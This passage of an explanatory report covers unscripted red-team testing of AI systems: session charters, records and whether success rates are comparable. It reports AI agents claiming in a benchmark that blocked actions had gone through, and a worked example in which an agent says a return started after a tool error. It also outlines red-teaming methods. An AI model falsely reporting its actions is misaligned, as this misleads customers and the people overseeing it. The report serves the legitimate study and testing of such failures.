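# Unscripted adversarial testing of AI systems: how sessions are organised and whether their results can be compared

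## What unscripted adversarial testing is and what it means to compare it

In unscripted adversarial testing, a tester looks for failures in an AI system by trying to make it misbehave, and decides what to try next from what the system has just done. The unscripted part comes from software testing, where testers have long distinguished between following a list of checks and exploring a program freely. The adversarial part comes from military planning. According to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for people who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, and AI developers adopted it from them.

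An invented case shows why the results are hard to compare. A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines and orders. Two testers get ninety minutes each with it. One, a former nurse, has three conversations in which the chatbot confidently gives a wrong dose for a child. The other, who used to look for security holes in websites, has one in which it discloses part of another customer's order. The developers repair both faults, release a new version a month later and send the same two people back for another ninety minutes each. The former nurse now finds nothing, and the security tester finds two new leaks.

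It is hard to tell whether the new version is safer, and even the original results are hard to interpret. They show that the old chatbot could fail in two ways, but not how often it failed with real customers or what a third tester would have found. The nurse may have found no failures in her second session because the repair worked, or because she mostly retried her old ideas.

### The basic terms

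Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave in ways its developer or users would not want. Official definitions add little to this. The 2023 US executive order on AI described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and Feffer and colleagues objected that this leaves open who should take part, with what resources, and how anyone should report the results. Practice also varies. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some instructions amounted to a request to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. In April 2025, ISO and IEC registered a project for an international specification, *Artificial intelligence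 — Testing of AI — Part 7: Red teaming*, which is to cover definitions and methods and may eventually reduce this variation.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard *Software and systems engineering* (2022) distinguishes scripted from unscripted testing. It defines scripted testing as testing based on a documented script. In unscripted testing, usually called exploratory testing, the tester designs and runs tests spontaneously, drawing on existing knowledge, rules of thumb about how software fails, and the results of earlier tests.

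Red teaming can be scripted, as when a developer sends the same thousand hostile prompts to every new model. Unscripted testing can also be automated. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft Research in which one model writes a test, the system under test responds, another model evaluates the response, and the result is used to choose the next test. The paper contrasts this with the common routine of submitting a fixed set of prompts, scoring the answers and stopping.

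A finding is one recorded failure of the system, after someone has merged the duplicates. The nurse's three conversations may count as three findings, or as one if the same confusion between a child's age and weight caused all three failures.

The judge decides whether a response counts as a failure. It can be a specialist reading transcripts, another language model, or a simple program that searches for certain words. *STAR* (2024), a paper proposing a more structured way to red team language models, cites earlier work in which raters often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

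The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge considers achieved, under a stated rule for counting attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because the usual figure counts goals rather than attacks. If a tester tries each of ten goals five times and succeeds once on each of three goals, the rate is 30 percent counted by goal and 6 percent counted by attempt. Unscripted testing makes the rate harder to calculate, because a tester who invents goals along the way has no fixed set to divide by.

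### Five levels of exploration

Sessions can be more or less scripted. *Exploratory Testing* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes five levels by what the charter contains. A charter is the short written mission a tester receives for a session. Each level below the freest adds something to the charter and leaves the tester less choice. The table applies this scale to the pharmacy chatbot.

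| Level | What the tester receives | A charter for the pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle | Only the thing to test | "Here is the chatbot. Test it." |
| High degree of exploration | One or more broad goals | "Find out whether the chatbot gives unsafe advice about medicines." |
| Medium degree of exploration | Goals plus restrictions, such as priorities, particular risks, tools or functions to cover | "Find out whether it gives unsafe doses for children. Stay with painkillers sold without prescription, and put overdoses first." |
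| Low degree of exploration | All of this, plus steps to follow; the tester still chooses the data | "Ask about a painkiller. Give a child's age. Correct the age. Ask for the dose again. Choose the painkiller and the ages yourself." |
| Fully scripted | Steps and data | The same four steps, with the painkiller, both ages and the wording of every question filled in. |

The former nurse and the security tester were probably working at one of the top two levels, so each chose what to ask based on their own experience. If both had received the charter on the bottom row, they would have typed the same questions. The answers might still have differed because many chatbots do not always answer the same question in the same way, but the difference would not have come from the testers' choice of questions.

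Ghazi and colleagues discussed the scale in focus groups with 20 people at four companies in Sweden, whose products ranged from security cameras to mobile phones. The participants thought the freer levels were better for finding important and unknown defects but worse for tracing coverage. One complained that developers want detailed steps for reproducing a defect, which free exploration tends not to produce. These are the opinions of people testing ordinary software, most of them at companies that worked mainly from scripts, and nobody counted the defects found at each level. Another difficulty is that results can depend on who does the testing. One participant said that "every time we get new people in the team, we find new defects". This is a reason to hire new people, but it also makes it harder to tell whether this year's product has fewer defects than last year's, because a change in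 the number found may come from a change of staff.

A companion paper, *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2017), treats the levels as points on a continuum and has a team divide its testing time between them. A team can therefore explore freely for part of the week and run narrow charters for the rest. But it can't get the full benefit of both in one session, because the tester no longer chooses what the charter fixes.

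### Three different comparisons

People who ask whether red-teaming results are comparable may have any of three comparisons in mind.

**Between testers.** Two people examine the same release, meaning a particular version of the model with its safeguards and settings. The system stays the same, so any difference in the results comes from the people, their charters, the judge or chance. Disagreement between testers is often useful. The pharmacy, for example, learned more from two unlike testers than it would have from two nurses. Disagreement becomes a problem when someone wants to score the chatbot, because the score would depend on who tested it.

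When two releases of one model are compared, the system changes and the developer hopes that everything else has stayed the same. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguishes retesting, which checks that a repair has removed a known fault, from regression testing, which checks that the change has not caused failures in parts of the system that nobody meant to modify. A team can do both with saved tests. If the developers replay the nurse's three conversations on the new chatbot and the doses come out right, they have evidence that this fault is gone, but they have learned little about whether the new version contains more undiscovered faults than the old one. To find out, somebody has to explore again, and differences between testers then affect the comparison again. Using the same testers does not fully solve this, since they have learned from their earlier session.

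Buyers and regulators would most like to compare different developers' models, but this is the comparison with the fewest things held constant. The companies may have different rules about what their models should refuse, and may give outside testers different kinds of access. Chouldechova and colleagues show that two equally safe systems can also come out with different success rates if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers.

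The three comparisons are easy to confuse because one often includes another. If version two had half as many findings as version one, but the team changed in between, the result compares testers as well as releases. A ranking of developers can have both problems. Evidence too weak to support that ranking can still be useful for other purposes. The pharmacy could reasonably hold back a release because of one leaked order, even with no idea how a competitor's chatbot would have done.

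### Coverage is not risk

Coverage is the share of some stated space that testing has reached. Risk measures describe how likely a failure is, or how bad it would be. Testing can provide one without the other. A tester might try every function of the chatbot and learn almost nothing about how often customers get a wrong dose, or might measure that rate precisely and never look at the ordering system.

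Any coverage figure needs a denominator, and in AI testing it is not obvious what that should be. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Twenty of them thought of red teaming as searching a vast space of possible prompts, and judged the search by attack success rate, coverage and diversity. One said the aim was to cover the whole space of possible queries, while another said the space was too large for anyone to traverse. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so their views may reflect research more than company practice, but nobody in either setting can usefully report what share of all possible prompts they have tried.

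Testers therefore measure coverage over a smaller space. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated method whose coverage score is the number of threat categories, out of six, that a run activates. The score is clear and easy to reproduce, but it is the same for a run that gets one result in each category as for a run that works through each of them for days. The paper sensibly reports severity and the share of failures that recur in independent trials separately, since the coverage score includes neither. A more ambitious denominator would be all the failures in the system, which is probably what most readers imagine when they see "coverage", but nobody knows that total.

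Zhang and colleagues' system shows how easily the two kinds of measure can be confused. It decides where to look next using an average risk score for each category of failure, and a category it has not yet tested has a score of zero. This does not harm the search, because the system starts with a broad sweep of the categories, but someone who read the scores too early would see the same zero for "tested, and no risk found" as for "never tested". Reports of sessions with human testers are ambiguous in the same way when they list findings but not where the testers looked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that a red team's failure to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low.

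The charter's instructions also limit which harms an exercise can reveal. For this reason, Feffer and colleagues conclude in their 2026 paper that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". If the pharmacy's charters mention only doses, the company learns very little about leaks from a report that lists none.

### Estimates and estimands

Statisticians call the quantity someone wants to know the estimand, and the number they obtain for it the estimate. Suppose a woman wants to know how long her drive to work takes on average over the year. She times it on five mornings and gets 34 minutes. The yearly average is the estimand and 34 minutes is the estimate. If all five mornings fell in the school holidays, the estimate is probably too low, and a more accurate watch won't fix that. Now suppose her neighbour reports 41 minutes for the same route but includes the time spent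 parking. They have measured different things, so they can't work out who has the faster drive by subtracting one number from the other.

Even tests with a fixed list of questions have this problem. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, explains that a single accuracy score can be used to measure how well a model does on the listed questions or to estimate how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The estimate is more uncertain because it has to account for the choice of questions. In NIST's analysis, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed list but not on the wider population.

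The narrower reading cannot be used to compare unscripted tests, because two testers never ask the same list of questions. Any comparison has to be about something wider, which somebody has to specify. For the pharmacy, it could be the share of next month's conversations in which a customer gets unsafe advice, the number of distinct faults in the chatbot, or the chance that a skilled person with ninety minutes can get at another customer's order. The two testers' findings are relevant to all three, but without further assumptions they are not a good estimate of any of them. The share of conversations is the hardest to estimate, because the testers were looking for trouble and most customers are not. Zhang and colleagues similarly caution that their system deliberately concentrates on weak spots, so its failure rates describe what the testing discovered and not how often failures occur in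 use.

### Five views and two questions

There are five main views on what to do about this. One is that such testing is valuable as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", showing that a failure can happen, but that people should stop reading its counts and rates as measurements of risk. A more optimistic view, which draws on *STAR*, is that shared charters and shared rules for judging can make sessions comparable enough to be useful. Some researchers would rather measure how much time or work it takes to break a system. Others would use the overlap between testers' findings to estimate how many failures remain undiscovered, since the more often independent testers find the same failures, the fewer are probably left. A fifth proposal is to replace human testers, who vary, with AI testers that a developer can run with the same settings on every release.

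Much of the disagreement is about how far the results depend on the tester and the instructions, and whether results for one release of a model still hold for the next. Evidence can help to answer both questions.

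## How a test session is organised and what record it leaves

Software test managers had to keep track of unscripted work long before anyone tested language models. In *Session-Based Test Management*, Jonathan Bach (2000) described a method that he and his brother James devised while leading an exploratory testing team for a demanding client. According to *Metrics*, a web page from James Bach's consulting company, Satisfice, they devised it at Hewlett-Packard. The team was looking for faults in a large, complicated product, and it changed plans constantly and kept little paperwork. Jonathan Bach still had to know every day what the testers had covered, what they had found and what to do next. He expected that if he just asked them, some would give detailed notes, some would tell stories about interesting bugs, and some would say little more than that they had tested things.

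He couldn't count completed test cases because the team didn't use test cases, and a count of bugs would not have shown him what nobody had tested. The brothers therefore made the session their unit of work.

### Charter, session, sheet and debriefing

A session starts with a charter. In Bach's example, for a program that displays maps, the charter was to analyse the View menu and report on areas of potential risk. A few keywords below the charter gave the part of the product, the operating system and the testing strategy. Testers chose these from a fixed list so that software could later add up the sessions by area.

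The lead writes charters in advance, each on an otherwise blank sheet, and puts them in a shared folder as a queue, which Bach called the hopper. A tester who finishes a session takes another sheet from it. When the client asked for extra testing, Bach could show them the queue and ask which waiting sessions the new request should go ahead of.

A charter can contain much more than a mission. Ghazi, Garigapati and Petersen (2017), in *Checklists to Support Test Charter Design in Exploratory Testing*, interviewed nine practitioners and collected 35 possible kinds of content, including earlier faults, expected behaviour, things to leave out and conditions for stopping. They offer these as options and did not measure which ones lead to better sessions. They also collected 30 factors that influence how people write charters, including who the tester is and how experienced they are. This could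 make testers harder to compare, because if a lead gives a novice a tighter charter than a veteran gets, a difference in their results could come from either the person or the instructions.

The session lasts about ninety minutes, though Bach's team did not time it strictly. They called it short if it was closer to forty-five minutes and long if it was closer to two hours. The tester takes no calls, reads no email and goes to no meetings. If an interruption is unavoidable, the tester suspends the session and resumes it later.

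Testers may leave the charter when they come across something important, which Bach called testing "on opportunity". If a charter proves unproductive, they abandon it and take another. If they spend nearly the whole session on something else, the manager rewrites the charter to match what they did and puts the original back in the queue. The rewriting helped Bach get the accurate totals he wanted for each area, but it makes testers harder to compare because a reader of the sheet can no longer see what the tester set out to find. An AI team that wants to compare sessions should keep both versions of the charter.

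Before the session ends, the tester completes the session sheet. It has eight parts: the charter, the tester's name, the starting time, a breakdown of the time spent, any data files, notes, bugs and issues. A bug is a concern about the product, while an issue is a question or problem about the testing or the project. On Bach's sample sheet, one bug is that the map program asks for the second CD when it is already in the drive. One issue is that he doesn't know which details the map should show at each zoom level. A script ran about eighty checks on every sheet and combined the sheets into tables by area, tester and day.

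The lead then debriefs the tester in a short conversation. Bach's agenda has the acronym PROOF:

- **Past:** what happened during the session?
- **Results:** what did the tester achieve?
- **Obstacles:** what got in the way of good testing?
- **Outlook:** what still needs doing?
- **Feelings:** how does the tester feel about all this?

New testers had their debriefing as soon as possible after the session, while experienced testers could cover several sessions in one debriefing. When Bach's team once tried working without debriefings, the sheets got worse and the figures drawn from them became meaningless. Completed sheets are therefore weak evidence unless someone has gone through them with the testers who wrote them.

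### Where the time goes

Testers record roughly how they split session time among designing and running tests, investigating and reporting bugs, and setup. Setup includes any other required work, such as configuring equipment, reading manuals and writing the sheet. Time when setup or bug investigation overlaps with testing counts only as testing. A split of 50 percent testing and 50 percent bug investigation therefore means the tester could have done twice as much testing if the product had worked. A separate pair of figures shows how testers split their time between charter and opportunity.

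These shares are rough estimates. On the sample sheet in Bach's article, they are 65% for testing, 25% for investigation and 20% for setup, which add up to 110%. Rescaled to total 100%, they become 59%, 23% and 18%. Bach's team normalised the figures before combining them, so an error like this had little effect, but a difference of a few points doesn't mean much.

Bach also wanted to know how much of the working day went into sessions. An eight-hour day has room for 5.333 ninety-minute sessions, so three testers working for ten days could complete at most 3 × 10 × 5.333 = 160. If they completed 62, they spent 61 percent of their time, the equivalent of 98 sessions, on other things.

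Bach found that over two months, his team spent 61 percent of its time on work outside sessions, 28 percent on testing within the charter, 1 percent on opportunity testing and 10 percent on bug investigation and setup. He had expected each tester to complete about three sessions a day, but they managed about two (39 percent of the 5.333 sessions that would fill a day is 2.08). In his summary, he said the testers spent only about a third of their time actually testing, and he suspected some continuing obstacle.

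The same proportions show that a reported total of hours can represent very different amounts of testing. Suppose a company reports forty hours of red teaming. A team like Bach's would have spent under twelve of those hours trying to make the system fail if the total covers all paid work, or about thirty if it covers only time in sessions.

Session counts are also useful for planning. In an example of Bach's, a team can expect to complete about 200 more sessions in four weeks. The product has 25 major areas, and the developers produce two builds a week, or eight in all. One session on each area of each build takes 25 × 8 = 200 sessions, which is all the team has time for. To test some areas more thoroughly, the team has to neglect others or find time for more sessions.

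Bach acknowledged that the figures could mislead. A confused or biased manager could distort them, a persuasive tester could slant both the sheet and the debriefing, and honest people could misunderstand the reporting rules. Some testers might also be far more productive than others, which is the most awkward problem for comparisons because the tables count everyone's sessions equally. Bach presented the method as a way to make exploratory testing more accountable, and his evidence was his own team's experience. That experience supports using session counts to manage work, but he did not try to show that they measure product quality.

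### What changes when the product is an AI system

Testers of AI systems can rely on much less than Bach's testers could. Bach's testers could usually reproduce a bug by repeating the same steps, and the program stayed the same until the next build. They could also agree on most bugs, although questions occasionally arose about matters such as zoom levels.

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using four temperatures and five seeds. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received different labels across the twenty combinations of temperature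 and seed. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the deliberate randomness, the labels for 5 to 12 percent of the requests changed with the seed, partly because the labelling model was inconsistent.

For one model, Larsen also found that single answers matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7 percent of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3 percent at the highest temperature. These percentages may not apply to adversarial testing of today's leading models, because the models Larsen tested are much weaker and the requests were plain, with no attempt to get round a refusal. Larger models have the problem too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on ordinary tasks and found that newer, more capable ones were only slightly more reliable.

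In *Seriously Testing LLMs* (2025), James Bach complains that enthusiasts demonstrate an AI tool once, when they should run it ten or fifty times and study the variation. In his own experiment, he repeatedly asks a model to find every item of some kind in a text, then repeatedly asks whether each item really appears there. Testing one model with one text, one kind of prompt and one temperature took 1,420 calls. A tester can choose what is worth repeating but could not make that many calls by hand in ninety minutes, so software has to make them.

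The system may also change while its name stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer particular models to other software. They sent each endpoint a very short prompt every hour for more than four months and recorded the model's probabilities for possible next words or word fragments. They checked whether the average probabilities had shifted by more than chance would explain, and found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks and eleven across 71 at another, Chutes.

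The method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so some of these changes may have had no effect on safety. Many testers can't use it, because only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through a popular gateway returned the probabilities. A system's behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with an altered system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. If one tester examined Grok before one of these incidents and another examined it after, they might have recorded the same model name for what were, in practice, different systems.

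Finally, a judge has to decide what counts as a failure, and the choice of judge affects the totals. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that 32 percent of requests received inconsistent labels with one judge and 27.3 percent with another.

An ordinary customer-service answer can raise the same difficulty. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, as CTV News reported in *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. A tester who got such an answer would need a rule, preferably written before the session, for whether a suggestion counts as a wrong promise.

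### What the record has to add

An AI session needs everything on Bach's sheet and several further fields.

| Field | What to record | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Exact version of each, how the tester reached the system, date and time | Whether two sessions tested the same release |
| System prompt and settings | Full text of the prompt; temperature and any limits on the answers | Whether a difference comes from the model or its instructions |
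| Tools | Which tools the agent could use, and whether they were live, simulated or blocked | Whether the agent held back or simply had no means to act |
| Transcripts | Every conversation, including those without a failure, with all tool calls and their results | What the system withstood |
| Attempts per goal | Each goal, the number of attempts and the number of successes | What to divide the failures by |
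| Repeat rate | For each finding, the number of replays and how many failed again | Whether the failure is a rare accident or happens every time |
| Judge and rubric | Who or what judged, the written rule, and any disagreement | Whether two teams counted the same things |
| Tester's experience | Knowledge of the subject, practice in testing, earlier sessions on this system | Whether a different tester explains a different result |

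The charter also belongs in anything the team publishes. If the team can't release the wording, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* recommends at least describing the charter's main features.

Tool calls need special care in the record, because an agent's account of what it did may be false. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 current models on 41 office tasks, three times each, in a simulated company. Software between the agent and the company's systems blocked every change and recorded everything the agent tried to do. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40 percent contained a violation. The most common violation, found in 290 runs, was a false claim about an action or a record. Typically, the system refused a change and the agent then told a customer or colleague that it had gone through,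 so someone reading only the conversation would not have noticed the false claim.

The tool results also matter when an agent gives the right answer. Some tasks included misleading text that the researchers had planted in the company's records, and the tool results let them check whether the agent had read the text and rejected it or had never come across it. The 40 percent rate is weak evidence about ordinary office work, because every task contained something likely to lead an agent astray, and the logging method is more useful than the rate for designing a session record.

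Plain counts are a better record of the repeat rate than a summary score. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by running each task several times, taking the share *p* of runs that succeed, calculating (2*p* − 1)² and averaging over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This is a sensible measure of predictability, but people deciding whether to release a product will also want to know how often a failure occurs, and a failure in two runs out of ten gets the same score, 0.36, as a failure in eight out of ten.

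Replaying a failure is also harder when it comes late in a conversation. The agent may answer the opening messages differently the next time, and then the tester's saved replies no longer make sense. For late failures, the record should include how many replays reached the point where the failure first appeared.

Recording all this by hand would be a heavy burden on testers. Bach warned that collecting data takes energy away from testing, and his sheet had far fewer fields. Software can easily fill in most of the new fields, since the test interface already handles the settings, messages and tool calls. The tester still has to record what each attempt was for and whether it succeeded.

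### A worked session

Suppose the pharmacy chain from the earlier example has extended its chatbot into an agent that can look up orders and start returns. The company refunds most goods within thirty days but never takes back medicines. Owen, who leads the testing, writes a charter about wrongly promised refunds and puts it in the queue. Marta picks it up. She worked four years in the chain's call centre and has done six earlier sessions, none on returns.

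She begins with the simplest case, asking for a refund on a packet of hay fever tablets. The agent refuses, then refuses again in five more conversations. She then tries an order that contains both the tablets and a thermometer, which the company does accept for return. In two conversations out of five, the agent promises to refund both. She saves one of these conversations, in which the mistake came in the first reply, and has a script send the same message in ten new conversations. Four of the ten replies contain the wrong promise.

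Marta also checks that the agent grants refunds it should grant, since an agent that refused everybody would never make a wrong promise. Sadon and colleagues include similar checks in their benchmark for this reason. During one of hers, the test copy of the order system goes down. The agent tells her that it has started the return, but the log shows only an error message. This has nothing to do with her charter, but she writes it down. Her completed sheet looks like this:

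| Part of the sheet | Entry |
|---|---|
| Charter | Find out whether the agent promises refunds that the returns policy does not allow. Leave medical advice alone. |
| Tester | Marta; four years in the call centre, six earlier sessions, none on returns |
| Start and length | 3 March, 10:00; normal session, 90 minutes |
| System | Agent release 2.1, with the supplier's model of 14 January and refund filter 1.3 switched on; test website |
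| Prompt and settings | System prompt revision 18 (attached); temperature 0.7 |
| Tools | Order look-up and returns, both on a test copy of the order system |
| Time | Testing 50%, investigation 30%, setup 20%; charter 90%, opportunity 10% |
| Attempts and failures | Medicine alone: 6 attempts, 0 failures. Medicine with a returnable item: 5 attempts, 2 failures. Item bought over thirty days ago: 5 attempts, 0 failures. Full-price refund on a discounted item: 4 attempts, 0 failures, 1 unclear. |
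| Checks | 3 permitted refunds; the agent agreed to all 3 |
| Judge and rubric | Marta. A failure is a statement that the company will refund an excluded item, or more than the customer paid. |
| Bugs | 1. Promises a refund on medicine in a mixed order; 4 of 10 replays failed. 2. Says it has started a return after the order system reports an error; seen once, not replayed. |
| Issues | Does "that should be fine" count as a promise? The order system was down for eight minutes. |
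| Notes | Not tried: gift cards, orders with more than two items |
| Data files | 23 transcripts with tool logs, plus 10 replays |

In the debriefing, Marta takes Owen through the session, including the unclear case. She had asked for a full-price refund on a discounted item, and the agent had answered that this should be fine. She did not count this as a failure because the agent had not definitely promised the refund. Owen thinks a customer would take the answer as a yes. They agree to count it as a failure, add a line to the rubric, and keep her original label beside the new one.

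That decision has a large effect on the totals. Before it, Marta had succeeded on one goal out of four (25 percent) and in two attempts out of twenty (10 percent). Now the rates are 50 and 15 percent. The agent's behaviour hasn't changed, but a reader who saw only the success rate by goal would think it had failed twice as often.

Owen asks what got in the way. Marta lost eight minutes to the outage, but it also led her to the second bug. She can't reproduce it because the order system is working again, so Owen writes a new charter to test what the agent tells customers when a tool fails. Another new charter covers larger mixed orders. When he asks how she feels about the session, she says she may have chosen mixed orders because they caused so many arguments in the call centre, so Owen gives the mixed-order charter to someone who has never worked there.

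The four failures in ten replays give the developers a baseline for testing a repair. If the true failure rate is 40 percent and the repair does nothing, a single retest still has a 60 percent chance of passing, but the chance that ten retests all pass is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Ten replays are therefore enough to expose a repair that has had no effect on this fault. They don't give a precise failure rate, because four failures in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

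### How published forms compare

To report the refund bug to the model's supplier, Marta's company would need a flaw-report form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve such forms and reporting schemes from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most of the forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to free text.

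Longpre and colleagues built an alternative, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts. Its required fields are a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the date. Optional fields include session identifiers for finding the logs, steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence and supporting files. Marta's first bug would fit well, and the four failures in ten replays could go in as statistical evidence. But the form is for reporting one flaw, so it has no obvious place for her six attempts with medicine alone, which found nothing. This hardly matters to a developer who wants to fix the bug, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to calculate failure rates from a collection of such reports, because they wouldn't know how many attempts had found no flaw.

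The required part is short as a compromise between the people who receive reports, who wanted detail, and security researchers, who warned that a long form would put reporters off. The system was still a demonstration when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, and it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

Templates for reporting whole evaluations are closer to what a session needs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has entries for the model versions tested, changes to the usual way of drawing out a model's abilities, the number of complete runs and the uncertainty of the score. If a model did the grading, the report should give its name and version. It should also include a sample transcript, which can work for a benchmark because the other questions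 resemble the sample, but gives little idea of what the tester did in the other conversations of an unscripted session.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a log of each run, differences between runs, patterns of failure and any changes evaluators made to the test while running it. Marta changed her approach after almost every answer, but in a benchmark such changes are exceptions that need explaining. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that reports on AI agents in finance include recurring failures, the frequency and severity of errors, prohibited actions the agent attempted, and how complete the record of each run is. It would be useful to add completeness to Marta's sheet, because if the software had lost a third of her transcripts, nobody could check whether the agent had behaved well in those conversations.

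The tester's experience is harder to find in these documents. Longpre and colleagues compared flaw-report forms, looking for details such as the reporter's name, affiliation and connection to the system, but had no category for skill. The closest match is an older list of questions for organisers about entire exercises, in a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues. The questions cover the team's expertise, incentives and possible blind spots, as well as the model version, safeguards, time limit and instructions. They wrote the list after reviewing six red-teaming exercises and finding no common standard for disclosure. The organisers of only three exercises had published examples of the harmful behaviour they found.

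## The case that such testing finds failures but does not measure risk

Marta ended her session on the pharmacy's refund agent with three failures in twenty attempts, or 15 percent. Only five of those attempts were mixed orders of medicine and a returnable item, a request on which the agent failed in four out of ten replays. If she had made all twenty attempts that way, she could have expected about eight failures, or 40 percent, from the same agent. She might have reported none if she hadn't thought of mixed orders and had kept asking it about medicine alone.

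A tester's failure rate is an average over the kinds of request she tried, weighted by how many attempts she made at each. It would measure the risk to customers only if her mix of requests resembled theirs, but a good tester deliberately chooses a different mix. With ninety minutes to work, she starts where she expects trouble and stays there if she finds some. If she sampled customers' requests at random, she would spend most of the session on things that work. The main reason to think that unscripted testing can't measure risk is that the freedom that helps testers find failures also makes their attempts unrepresentative.

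On this view, a finding is useful even without a failure rate. The pharmacy can fix the mixed-order fault without knowing whether it would have affected one customer in ten or one in ten thousand.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, formalises this point for the question of whether a system can produce some harmful output at all. If a test procedure would wrongly report a reproduced failure for only 1 percent of systems that cannot produce the output, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can produce it by about 100. A clean result hardly changes those odds, because testing would probably have missed a rare failure anyway.

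But showing that a system is capable of a failure may not be very informative. Theoretical work suggests that a sufficiently long prompt can draw out any response that a language model has some chance of giving, which would mean that almost every model is capable of almost any failure. A finding is more useful if it shows that the failure happens under realistic conditions, as when Marta's customer asked an ordinary question and got the wrong promise in the first reply. If the failure is giving out dangerous information, it also matters whether the answer helps anyone do harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and says that reports rarely compare that content with what people could have done using an ordinary web search.

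### Microsoft's red team and James Bach

Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had worked on more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from that work, one of which is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark puts the same questions to several models, which makes them easy to compare, but its designers must already know what kind of harm to ask about. The red team often starts before that is known. When new models seemed more persuasive than existing chatbots, the team asked whether a scammer could use one, and connected a model to speech software to demonstrate an automated scam. The demonstration showed that somebody could build such a system, but it did not measure how often the scam would succeed.

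In another case, the team found that a video-processing service used an outdated component through which an attacker could potentially reach internal systems. In response to this single finding, the service's developers updated the component and cut off its network access.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that people can usually reproduce conventional security flaws like this one, explain them and agree how serious they are, all of which is much harder with harmful content.

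Microsoft's red team still sees a use for measurement. To find out whether an image generator reproduced gender stereotypes, testers sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The team also says that automated testing at scale helps to estimate how likely a failure is. But it considers finding new failures and comparing models to be separate jobs, and Microsoft leaves benchmarking to partner teams. These views draw on one company's experience, though across many products.

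James Bach has made a broader argument about ordinary software for over twenty years. *Value without Numbers* (2002) was a magazine article for testers who are asked, "What is your group saving the company?" On Satisfice's page for the article, he advises readers to stop worrying about quantifying success and learn to assess it instead. He explains why at greater length in *Assess Quality, Don't Measure It* (2026, first published in 2019). He says quality depends on the product, the people using it and their circumstances, so it can change while the product stays the same. There is also no accepted formula for combining everything people care about into one number.

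Companies therefore count something easier, such as bugs, and employees learn to improve the count. Bach lists ways to do this without improving the product, including hiring only junior testers and putting several problems into each bug report. A red team manager could do much the same by combining more findings into one or sending testers back to an area they have already exhausted.

He would rather have testers explain what they tested and ignored, what they found, and what it means for the business. In *Two “Scoops” of “Bugs”* (2025), a repost of a 2010 essay, he says that when he reports a lot of bugs, he means more trouble than he expected and more than a reasonable person would accept. The listener should ask what he is comparing it with.

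This is consistent with the session counts that Bach and his brother devised, since those counts describe the testers' work. He also accepts that numbers can be clues to quality, and warns mainly against using them for control. In *A New Paradigm for Collecting and Interpreting Bug Metrics*, he says that using them this way tends to promote dysfunctional behaviour.

His argument is more convincing about quality in general than about particular risks. The share of next month's conversations in which the agent promises an excluded refund is a meaningful number, even if people disagree about a few borderline answers. Anyone who denies that red-team results measure that risk has to show that the sessions don't estimate it well.

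### When two success rates are comparable

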